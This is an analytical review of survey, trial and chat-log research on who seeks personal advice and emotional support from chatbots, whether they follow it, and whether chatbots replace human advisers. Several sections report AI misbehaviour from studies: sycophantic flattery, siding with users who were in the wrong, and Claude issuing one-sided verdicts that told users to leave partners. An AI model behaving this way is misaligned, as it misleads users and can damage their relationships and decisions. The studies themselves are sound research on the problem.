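Researchers can't separate the effects of ageing, generation and changing times with a single survey, because everyone who is 24 in 2026 was born at about the same time. Repeating the survey helps only partly. Age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so a steady trend in the figures fits several combinations of the three effects equally well. Researchers have to assume something about one effect to estimate the other two.

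The share of people aged 30 to 49 who use chatbots rose from 41% in 2024 to 61% in 2026. Only about a tenth of that age group is replaced by younger people in two years, so most of the rise must come from people who started using chatbots during that time. This rules out the simplest generational explanation of chatbot use in general, that older people never take it up. For emotional support, Pew has published one measurement by age, from February 2026, and a single measurement can't separate the effect of age from that of generation.

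### Sex

Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 11% of women and 8% of men use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Slightly fewer women than men use chatbots at all (47% against 50%), so the gap is wider among users, at about 23% of women and 16% of men. The same share of women and men, 4%, use chatbots for companionship.

Elon found the opposite, with 30% of men and 24% of women counted as companion users. Amusement is again the likely reason, because Pew found the same six-point gap in using chatbots for fun (28% of men and 22% of women). *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a study of emotional support in several countries, found no significant difference between the sexes. The most reasonable conclusion is that, among chatbot users, women ask for emotional support slightly more often than men.

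Pew also found that 9% of men but only 4% of women use Claude, so Anthropic's logs come from a group with about two men for every woman, at least in the United States. This imbalance can't explain much of why relationships make up so little of Claude's use compared with ChatGPT's. At Pew's rates of 16% for men and 23% for women, about 18% of such a group would ask for support or advice, compared with about 20% of an evenly balanced group.

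### Race and ethnicity

White Americans are the least likely to use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026) reports rates of 7% for White adults, 13% for Hispanic adults, 15% for Black adults and 17% for Asian adults (English speakers only). In Elon's survey, companion use follows the same order among the groups both surveys report, at 24% of White, 29% of Hispanic and 31% of Black internet users.

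Asian adults are the most likely to use chatbots, at 70%, compared with just under half of each other group. Among users, about 15% of White, 24% of Asian, 27% of Hispanic and 31% of Black adults turn to chatbots for support or advice. White and Black adults are almost equally likely to use a chatbot, but Black users are about twice as likely to turn to it for support or advice.

Age probably explains some of this, since a group with more young adults will have more people who ask. In an invented example, one group has 30% of its members under 30 and 11% over 65, while another has 17% under 30 and 27% over 65. With plausible shares for the ages in between, Pew's rates for each age band would put the share who ask at about 12% in the younger group and 9% in the older one, so age alone could produce a gap of about three points. Pew checked that the main racial differences it describes persist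 after accounting for gender, age, income and education, but emotional support isn't among the uses it discusses there.

### Schooling and income

Better-off people use chatbots more, even though people who can't afford a therapist or a lawyer have the most to gain from free advice. Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of lower-income adults use one, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults. The differences by education in the Elon survey were smaller but in the same direction. Among people with no more than a high-school education, 25% were companion users, compared with 32% of those with a postgraduate degree. *From Chatbots to Confidants* also found that people who use chatbots for emotional support tend to have more education and higher social status than people who don't.

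Money may still affect why people ask. Pew's income table covers chatbot use in general, and well-paid office workers have more reason to use a chatbot. To test the cost explanation, researchers could compare poorer and richer people who already use chatbots, and see whether the poorer ones bring them more of their legal, medical and emotional problems.

About half of American adults don't use chatbots. When Pew asked them why, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason. Worries about privacy and accuracy came next. Fewer than a third cited not knowing how, and fewer than a fifth cited fear of being judged.

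### What ChatGPT's logs show about age and sex

For each topic, OpenAI publishes the share of September 2026 messages that each age group sent, and the shares from users with typically masculine and typically feminine first names. These figures are easy to confuse with the share of each group's messages that concern the topic, which is what matters here. One can calculate the second from the first:

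topic's share of a group's messages = group's share of the topic's messages × topic's share of all messages ÷ group's share of all messages

For example, if people aged 18 to 24 sent 30% of all messages and 45% of the messages on some topic, that topic would make up a share of their messages 1.5 times as large as its share of everyone's. Adjusting for total use matters because young people send so many messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users under 35 still sent the largest share of messages, so they will probably send most of the messages on almost any topic.

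Even the corrected figure would not measure guidance-seeking, because the published topics group relationships with games and small talk. In the 2025 ChatGPT paper, users with typically female names sent relatively more messages about writing and practical guidance, while users with typically male names sent relatively more about technical help and finding information. That fits the small lead for women that Pew found, but practical guidance also includes tutoring.

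OpenAI doesn't ask users for their gender, so it guesses from their first names. It accepts a name only if more than 95% of people with that name are of one gender, according to outside name lists. Quartz reports that the 2025 study marked ambiguous and unlisted names as "unknown" and left them out, so people named Alex are likely to be missing from the figures.

A few wrong guesses about gender would only slightly shrink the measured gap between women and men. If 5% of the people in each name group were really of the other gender, a true gap of ten points would appear as nine. Such a low error rate assumes that the name lists suit the country. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy but a woman's name in much of the world, according to *Creating a World Gender Name Dictionary*, from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

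Users whose names can't be classified are a bigger problem, because some languages have far more gender-neutral names than others. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared guesses based on names with what academic authors said about themselves, and found that the mistakes fall unevenly across groups. A statement like "women now send most ChatGPT messages" describes only people whose names a list could classify, who are not a random sample of users.

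### Teenagers

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and their parents, conducted in September and October 2025. Among the teenagers, 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, so at most 28% had done either.

The 12% among teenagers is lower than the 20% among adults under 30, which is weak evidence that stage of life matters. Teenagers have fewer decisions to make about jobs, rent and partners. If only birth year mattered, they should be at least as likely to have the habit as people in their twenties. But the comparison is rough because Pew surveyed the adults more than four months later and asked a slightly different question.

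Teenagers may also have underreported such use. The polling firm Ipsos recruited them through their parents, and a 15-year-old who has asked ChatGPT how to come out to his mother may not want to say so in a survey she signed him up for. The results represent only teenagers who live with their parents, which leaves out some of those with the fewest adults to ask for advice.

The chatbots teenagers use vary with household income. According to ConnectSafely's *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills*, 62% of teenagers in higher-income households use ChatGPT, a larger share than in other households. Character.ai, an app for talking to invented characters, is more common among lower- and middle-income teenagers, 14% of whom use it.

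### People with fewer people to ask

*I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that LGBTQ+ participants were less likely than other participants to have used chatbots for personal questions, though people with few confidants might be expected to use them more. The study recruited participants online in August and September 2026 and kept 73 usable responses, 60 of them from LGBTQ+ people. Each participant read 15 scenarios about mental health, gender and sexual health, or relationships, and said whether they had used a chatbot for something similar. LGBTQ+ participants were 8.5 percentage points less likely to have done so in a given scenario, and 10 points less likely when the scenario concerned relationships.

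The comparison group had only 13 people, so the first of these estimates is consistent with anything from 18.6 points less to half a point more. The paper reports that 29.4% of the comparison group had used a chatbot in at least one scenario, but 29.4% of 13 is not a whole number of people, so the figure is probably an average across scenarios. The study recruited in many countries at first and then only in the United States, so the two groups may also differ in nationality.

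The written answers are more informative than the percentages. Some participants used a chatbot because they had no supportive friends or family, couldn't pay for professional help, or thought it might be less biased against them than the people they knew offline. Others avoided chatbots because they worried about privacy or expected flattery. Some isolated people had a reason to use chatbots but avoided them because they distrusted the technology.

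The Elon survey collected similar accounts from people with illnesses and disabilities. One respondent, isolated by poor health, relies on AI "to fulfill my social needs". An autistic respondent uses it "to translate conversations and plan my responses". Another has a therapist but tells only the chatbot how bad their bipolar disorder is, because they fear the therapist would insist on inpatient treatment.

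These comments show why some people ask, but they can't show whether disabled or isolated people ask more than others. Pew's demographic tables divide chatbot users by sex, race, age, income and party, but not by disability or whether they live alone.

In the Elon survey, 38% of companion users agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, or evenings spent with a chatbot may leave less time for friends. Losing a job could also make people lonely and give them more time to chat. All three explanations would produce the same association between loneliness and chatbot use in a one-time survey.

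Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) asked 496 adults how chatbots had affected their loneliness. About 10% said it had become better and 5% worse, while 45% reported no change and 40% had never used a chatbot. Among those who had used one, about 17% said better and 8% worse. But nobody knows how lonely users would have been without the chatbot. A better test would randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and others not to, then compare their loneliness after several months.

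### Countries

*From Chatbots to Confidants* is one of the few surveys to have asked the same question about personal use in more than one country. It compared people who use chatbots for emotional support with people who don't. The two groups differed most in age. They also differed in education, social status, marital status and religion, though the effects were small to moderate. These differences varied noticeably between countries, particularly in the UK and the USA, so the profile of an American user is a poor guide to users elsewhere.

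ChatGPT's logs cover more countries but provide less information about personal use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users with typically feminine names send far more messages than those with masculine names in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, and far fewer in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that the share of messages from users over 35 grew by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia, but only slightly in most of Southeast Asia. If people in one country ask ChatGPT about their marriages more often than people in another, the reason may be a difference in who uses ChatGPT rather than a difference in culture.

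### Do the people who use it most think it does harm?

Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. On loneliness, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt the people who use them for support, and 19% said they do more to help. The figures were 36% and 17% for depression, and 29% and 22% for stress. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for support the most, were also the most likely to say that chatbots hurt lonely people, at 49%.

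The puzzle mostly disappears once the people who weren't sure are set aside.

| Age | Hurt lonely people | Help lonely people | Not sure | "Hurt", as a share of those who chose hurt or help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% | 68% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 23% | 25% | 63% |
| 50–64 | 36% | 19% | 29% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% | 74% |

Among people who chose a side, those over 65 are the most pessimistic. This is also true for depression, where 80% of over-65s who chose a side said "hurt", compared with 64% of under-30s. Young adults are more likely to say that chatbots do harm largely because they are more likely to have an opinion. In Pew's February survey, 66% of them had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 20% of people over 65.

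Only one in five young adults uses chatbots for support, so the 49% who think chatbots hurt lonely people (two thirds of those with an opinion) could all be people who don't use them this way. The racial groups that use chatbots for support the most are also the least pessimistic, which is consistent with this. Among those with an opinion on loneliness, 73% of White adults said "hurt", compared with about 60% of Hispanic and Black adults and 40% of Asian adults.

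Users can also be pessimistic about other people's use while happy with their own. In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI and 16% said they feel worse, yet a majority expected AI to make people more isolated. Pew asked about "people who use them", which may have made respondents think of someone more fragile than themselves, perhaps from a news story. Young adults are also the most pessimistic about AI as a whole. In February, 48% of them expected it to be bad for society and 14% expected it to be good.

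Pew drew its February and June samples from the same panel, so some people probably answered both surveys. Matching their answers would show whether the young adults who ask chatbots for support are the ones who think it does harm.

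## Do people act on the advice?

Most people who get personal advice from a chatbot say afterwards that they followed it. In a British trial with a follow-up two to three weeks later, 76% said so. That figure is self-reported, and the trial can't show how many would have done the same without asking.

Surveys of reach count everyone who asks, including people who ignore the answer and people who had already made up their minds.

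### Finding it helpful

In Elon University's poll, 59% of AI companion users, or about 16% of adult internet users, said AI was very or moderately helpful in making personal decisions. Only 38% of companion users had asked for advice on personal matters in the past six months, so some of those who found AI helpful may have been thinking of decisions about health or money, which people don't always call personal matters.

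Among the same companion users, 71% agreed that AI gives them good advice, but only 46% had "complete" or "a lot of" trust in its information and advice. So at least a quarter rated the advice as good without strongly trusting it. Thirty-five percent said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much.

None of this shows that anyone did what a chatbot recommended. A person can find a chatbot helpful because its suggestion was so obviously wrong that they realized what they wanted to do instead.

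### A trial that asked people later

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 British adults through Prolific, in a sample that broadly matched the census. Each person chose health, careers or relationships, then answered 16 questions that steered them towards one problem, such as whether they slept badly or felt undervalued at work. They then discussed the problem for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most popular models at the time.

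The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine versions of the chatbot. Eight gave personal advice and differed in whether the researchers had told them to put safety first, make their advice concrete, or use personal information about the participant. The control group, about 250 people, talked with the ninth about a hobby.

About 95% of participants came back for the second session. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. Even if every dropout had ignored the advice, the 75.6% would fall only to about 72%.

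Of the three features the researchers varied, only personal information made a reliable difference, raising the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger in ordinary use, because a commercial chatbot may remember months of conversations. Familiarity may matter as well. In *Tailored to you*, repeated use over five days changed how competent, useful and close people found a chatbot more than personalisation did.

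People followed the advice more often when they talked about health (73.0%) than about relationships (70.5%) or careers (64.8%). All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the researchers probably calculated them on a different base. Religious believers, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. Zheng and colleagues found that religious people also ask chatbots for moral advice more often.

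### What "I followed the advice" can mean

The advice may have involved only very small changes. For concrete advice, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to suggest things like an activity, a new habit or getting in touch with someone, and gave avoiding coffee before bedtime as an example. A person counts as having followed the advice whether they skipped a coffee or quit their job.

The 76% is best judged against the hobby group. Nearly six in ten of them also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although they had come to talk about gardening or board games. Some of these reports must come from a general readiness to try a harmless suggestion, or to tell a researcher that one did. The 16-point gap between the groups shows that people act more often on advice about a problem than on tips about a hobby, which is unsurprising, since a problem gives them a reason to act.

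Nobody in the trial got advice from a human, so it doesn't show that people follow chatbots more readily than they follow other people. Luettgau and colleagues contrast their result with older research in which people took advice selectively and distrusted algorithms, but those studies used different tasks. Someone who rejects a computer's forecast may still take its suggestion to go for a walk.

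It also can't show how many people would have acted anyway. Many had probably chosen a problem they were already trying to solve. People were more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising, which suggests that the advice had some effect. If the chatbot had merely repeated their plans, they should have been less likely to follow surprising advice. This is only a correlation, though, since the researchers didn't control how surprising the advice was.

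People's stated intention to follow the advice, measured at the end of the chat, strongly predicted whether they later reported following it. That gives some support to studies that measure only intentions, such as *Tailored to you*. But both measures are self-reports, and someone who wants to appear consistent will give the same answer twice.

The 76% is best understood as the share of people who say they did at least one thing a chatbot suggested. If the same share applied to the 10% to 15% of American adults who ask chatbots for personal advice, about 8% to 11% of adults would have acted on it. The true share could be higher, because people who go to a chatbot unprompted probably want an answer more than people paid to take part in a study. The share of adults who changed a decision because of the advice could be much lower.

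### Serious problems and risky advice

Luettgau and colleagues were most concerned that people seemed to follow risky advice as readily as safe advice. They used a language model to rate the main advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take, then combined the ratings into a measure of stakes. Even when the stakes were high or very high, more than 60% of people said they had followed the advice.

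The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Among people who had discussed a personal problem, the estimated effect of higher stakes on following the advice was negative (−0.08), with plausible values from −0.17 to 0.01. That range barely includes zero, so people quite likely follow advice somewhat less when the stakes are high. The researchers describe most of the issues people raised as relatively low-stakes.

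Unlike the riskiness of the advice, the severity of the problem affected whether people said they had followed it. They were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems. For problems they rated as very severe, the rate fell to 62%.

### Did it make them feel better?

The trial also used questionnaires to measure well-being, including mood, anxiety, sleep and social life. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the groups did not differ. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression and anxiety, so advice from the chatbot didn't raise that risk.

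People who followed the advice felt better at follow-up than people who didn't, but the gap was at least as large when the advice was about a hobby. People who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is.

The control group also talked to a friendly chatbot for 20 minutes, so the trial compares two kinds of conversation and doesn't show whether either is better than none. Three weeks is a short time to judge advice about a career or a marriage. Someone who leaves a bad job on good advice may feel worse for a month, while someone who takes flattering advice to cut off a brother may feel relieved at first and regret it later.

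### When people hand over the decision

Chat logs can show how people ask for advice and whether they are still deciding for themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined both in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about the world are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Deferring to someone, as a patient does to a good doctor, isn't disempowering in itself. Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning how much risk of it a conversation created.

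A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of three patterns.

| Pattern | What the risk is | Example of a severe case | Severe, share of conversations | Moderate or severe, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot leads the user to false beliefs | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.5% |
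| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | A user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.5% |
| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the chatbot | A user hands over many decisions in several parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.9% |

The last column shows the number of conversations that the researchers sorted into groups for each pattern (7,200, 7,883 and 13,172), divided by 1.5 million. This assumes that all of those conversations came from the main sample.

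Severe cases are rare, but rates vary widely by topic. About 40% of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three patterns. The figure was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% for those about health. For someone asking about a marriage, the 8% is more relevant than the overall average.

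These percentages are reported more precisely than the check on the grading supports. When the researchers compared Opus 4.5's grades with those of human raters, more than 95% were within one level on a four-level scale. A classifier could grade every moderate case as severe and still pass that test. For severe reality distortion, false alarms in fewer than one conversation in a thousand would be enough to produce the whole 0.076%.

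### The chatbot as judge

In the cases closest to a moral decision, Claude acted as what Sharma and colleagues call a "moral arbiter". Their software summarised groups of similar conversations, and the phrases in the summaries are illustrations, not users' exact words.

One group of conversations, ranging from 15 exchanges to more than 200, was about romantic relationships. Users asked things like "am I wrong" and "does he love me". Having heard only one side, Claude called their partners manipulative, toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave or block them. It did little to help users work out what treatment they would accept. According to the summary, users ended relationships based on these verdicts.

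Another group of conversations covered disputes with neighbours, employers, relatives and institutions. Claude sometimes divided the blame into percentages, as if it had evidence from both sides, and praised aggressive tactics. Among all conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgement distortion, nearly every user had asked for a verdict, and few disputed it.

In cases of action distortion, users mostly asked Claude what to say, and it wrote complete messages to dates, partners and family members, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users typically replied with something like "perfect" and came back for the next message.

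The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). In the action distortion cases, people had sent messages that Claude wrote, often to a partner or an ex, and expressed regret with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements.

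These counts are weak evidence of how many users followed the advice. A bad decision was counted only if the user acted, regretted it, returned to the same conversation and said so. The 270 is a minimum, because it leaves out a man who sent the message and got a second date, as well as one who regretted sending it but told his sister instead of Claude. Finding no distorted value judgements is even less informative, because a woman who has adopted Claude's low opinion of her husband thinks of it as her own and has nothing to regret.

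Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average, and they became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed or whether different people had started leaving feedback.

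### How often the advice is flattery

Whether following advice is bad for people depends on the advice. One way to judge its quality is to measure sycophancy. Anthropic used a classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

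Few guidance conversations are about spirituality, so relationships account for the largest number of sycophantic ones. About a quarter of the roughly 4,500 relationship conversations were sycophantic. That is about 1,100 conversations, or a third of all the sycophantic guidance conversations in the sample.

Anthropic attributes the 16-point gap in sycophancy partly to pressure from users, who pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and in 15% on average elsewhere. Pushback doubles the rate of sycophancy, but six more points of pushback would add only about half a point of sycophancy (0.06 × 9 = 0.54). Most of the gap must come from something else, probably from the chatbot getting only one side of the story from a person who is upset.

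Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations that reproduced these pressures. The halved rate in relationship guidance is for Claude Opus 4.7 relative to Opus 4.6, and the newer model also improved in other domains. For the test, the company took real conversations in which older models had given in, presented the earlier replies to the new model as its own, and graded what it wrote next. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said, but choosing conversations where older versions of Claude had failed may favour a newer one. The test shows that the model improved on difficult cases, but its results aren't comparable with the 25%.

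### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots flatter people and how the flattery affects them.

The researchers first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

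The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The first experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight rounds. Afterwards, participants in all three experiments rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after sycophantic replies than after critical ones.

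| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined quarrel, human or AI label | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects are smallest in the experiment closest to real life. People know much more about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones and may already have made up their minds. Half a point on a seven-point scale is still a noticeable change after one short chat.

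People also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. In these messages, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody had to send it.

A more serious limitation is that the experiments compared a chatbot that agreed with one that disagreed, with no neutral condition. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite than they would have been alone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues say they lacked a neutral comparison because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, either. Some participants may have been right, in which case the critical chatbot gave them bad advice.

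Participants still rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. This preference matches the thumbs-up ratings in Claude's feedback data and is a reason to doubt that customers will push companies towards franker chatbots.

Knowing about the problem didn't protect people much. Those who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than people who thought a person had, but it changed their views by about as much. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that flags flattery, overconfidence and other problems while people use a chatbot. Nearly all of the 45 frequent users who tried it for two weeks said they had become more aware of the risks, but the researchers saw no clear change in their behavior. A warning label might make people warier of chatbots without making them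 less likely to act on the advice.

### When following the advice is the right thing to do

A high follow rate is good news if the advice is good, and some evidence suggests that much of it is. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies with 210 people in which experts compared the most upvoted advice on Reddit with advice from language models. The experts ranked the models higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o scored better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so even experts may prefer the more flattering adviser. Reddit is a fair comparison for people who would otherwise have asked strangers online, but a weak one for people with access to a good lawyer.

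Dangerous advice seems to be rare. Luettgau and colleagues had professionals, including clinicians and relationship counsellors, rate examples of harmful and harmless advice, then trained a classifier on the ratings to intercept harmful replies before participants saw them. After checking the flagged replies by hand, they judged that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply. These counts leave out any harmful replies the classifier missed, and the professionals' agreement about how harmful a piece of advice was ranged only from slight to fair.

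Advice can do damage without being dangerous in this sense. "You were right to stop calling her" would pass a safety filter but could end a friendship. The reply is harmful only if the user was wrong, and neither the filter nor the chatbot can determine that from one side of the story.

Some people told Claude they couldn't afford a professional. For people in that position, a chatbot's advice should often be compared with no advice. Someone who learns from a chatbot that a debt collector has no right to threaten them, and stops paying a bill they never owed, has gained from relying on it. Nobody has measured how common such gains are. The British trial measured how people felt after a few weeks, and Claude's logs contain the regrets of those who came back to complain, but neither shows how the decisions turned out.

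## Do chatbots replace other advisers or add to them?

Chatbots probably both replace other advisers and add to them. People bring chatbots some questions they would otherwise have asked a friend or colleague, and others they would not have asked anyone. In the strongest trial so far, regular ChatGPT users saw other people slightly more when they gave up AI for two weeks. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether people who ask chatbots for advice see therapists, doctors or clergy less.

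### Why one survey can't settle it

People who start asking chatbots for advice should ask friends and professionals less often if chatbots replace other advisers, and as often as before if chatbots add to them. In the second case, people should ask chatbots either about problems they also discuss with someone else or about things they would not have asked anyone else.

Suppose a survey finds that 60% of people who ask chatbots for advice also talk problems over with friends, compared with 75% of everyone else. Chatbots may have replaced friends for some of these users, if 75% of them used to talk to friends too. But the share may always have been 60%, with chatbots adding to the advice of people who had fewer friends to confide in. To find out which is true, researchers need to know what the same people did before they used chatbots, or to randomly assign who uses one.

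The opposite result would be just as ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues found that religious Americans seek moral advice more often from both chatbots and other sources. This doesn't establish that chatbots add to other advisers, because people who like advice could consult both and still ask their friends less than they used to.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. As with loneliness in the Elon poll, this doesn't show whether the lower well-being or the AI use came first.

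### Whom people prefer, and whom they ask first

The poll for the Social Market Foundation seems to support the view that chatbots replace other advisers. Among British adults who ask AI about personal matters, 54% rated its help above that of family and friends, and another 30% rated the two equally, according to Christian Daily International. These users make up 21% of adults, so about 11% of all adults rate AI's help above that of family and friends.

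But that group probably leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and found it useless. The rest must also have had some experience of both kinds of adviser to compare them, as we would expect if people use chatbots in addition to other advisers. The 54% have a reason to stop asking their friends, but the poll doesn't show that they have stopped.

A South Korean survey asked more directly about behaviour. The recruitment platform Jinhaksa Catch asked 1,110 Generation Z jobseekers where they turn first when something is troubling them, as 김 (2026) reports in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*.

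| First port of call | Share |
|---|---|
| Friends | 31% |
| Generative AI | 26% |
| Family | 18% |
| Romantic partner | 13% |
| Mentor | 5% |
| Professional counsellor | 4% |
| Other | 3% |

About seven in ten young jobseekers in the survey still go to a person first. Ten years ago, the 26% who go to AI first would have done something else, but the survey can't show how many would have gone to a friend and how many would have kept the problem to themselves. It records only the first choice, so someone who asks ChatGPT and then a friend is counted only under AI. Young jobseekers may also be unusual, because many of their worries are about applications and interviews, where a chatbot can do much of the work.

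Companion users in the Elon poll, run by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), are less enthusiastic. Most (59%) would rather talk with friends or family, 11% would rather talk with AI, and 27% value both equally. Those who prefer AI are about 3% of adult internet users. If companion users could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% wouldn't miss it at all.

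The British and American results are compatible because the Social Market Foundation asked people whose help was better, while Elon asked whom they would choose to talk to. A man can prefer talking to his sister and still think ChatGPT gives better advice about his divorce.

### What people tell a chatbot and nobody else

In the Elon poll, 39% of companion users said they occasionally tell AI things they would not tell other people. If they mean this literally, those conversations do not replace talking to another person, and this is the best survey evidence that chatbots add to other advisers. But some of these people might eventually have told someone if they had not had a chatbot.

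Elon University published a selection of respondents' explanations. One person argues with a boyfriend about how often they should have sex, and writes to ChatGPT about it but never mentions it to friends. Another brings up problems they have no one to ask about. In both cases, the chatbot clearly adds to other advisers. But a third person can cry to AI "instead of bothering my husband and my friends and family", so there the chatbot replaces them. Because respondents chose whether to explain and Elon chose which answers to print, the published answers can't show how common each case is.

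Teenagers give a similar reason for confiding in chatbots. *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports a Knight Foundation and Ipsos survey in which 48% of high-school students who used chatbots felt freer to speak to them than to the people in their lives. The title overstates this finding, because people can write freely in a diary without trusting it to advise them.

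Participants in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study, explained why they ask AI for help with communication instead of someone they know. One said that asking other people is embarrassing and makes him feel he owes them a favour. Several complained that friends and family back them whatever they say, and they wanted a more objective view. AI may not have given them one, since Anthropic's study found that Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of relationship conversations.

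In 22% of Claude's guidance conversations (about 8,300), the user mentioned having also sought support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true share is probably higher, because users may not mention that they have asked anyone else, though some of the 22% may have consulted only a website. Some users said they had come to Claude because they could not afford or reach a professional. For them the chatbot filled a gap, sometimes on a serious matter. Anthropic found people asking about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt.

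### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for displacement by having people stop using AI. Between May and July 2026 they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

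The people who gave up AI for two weeks became about 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group, enough to move an average person from the 50th to roughly the 46th percentile of loneliness. They also reported more social support (0.10) and more in-person interactions (0.18). The gap in daily interactions widened over the two weeks, while the time they spent working didn't change noticeably. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. They also reported still using AI less, which may explain part of the lasting effect.

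In written answers at the end, 42% of the two-week group reported little or no change in their social lives. Another 7.7%, about 20 participants, said they had turned to other people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. For example, some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues.

These effects are small, and the evidence for the effect on loneliness is not strong (p = 0.028). Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects three times as large. Participants also knew they had given up AI when they rated their own loneliness. More of the comparison group dropped out (26%, against 14% of the two-week group), although a one-day break was meant to keep dropout rates similar. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar results. They also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have left out the people who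 rely on it most.

The trial is still the best evidence that ordinary chatbot use displaces some contact with people. It is weaker evidence about personal advice, because only 3.2% of participants' earlier conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Displacement could be greater for personal advice, since giving it is a large part of what friends do for each other, or smaller, if many people tell chatbots things they would never have told a friend.

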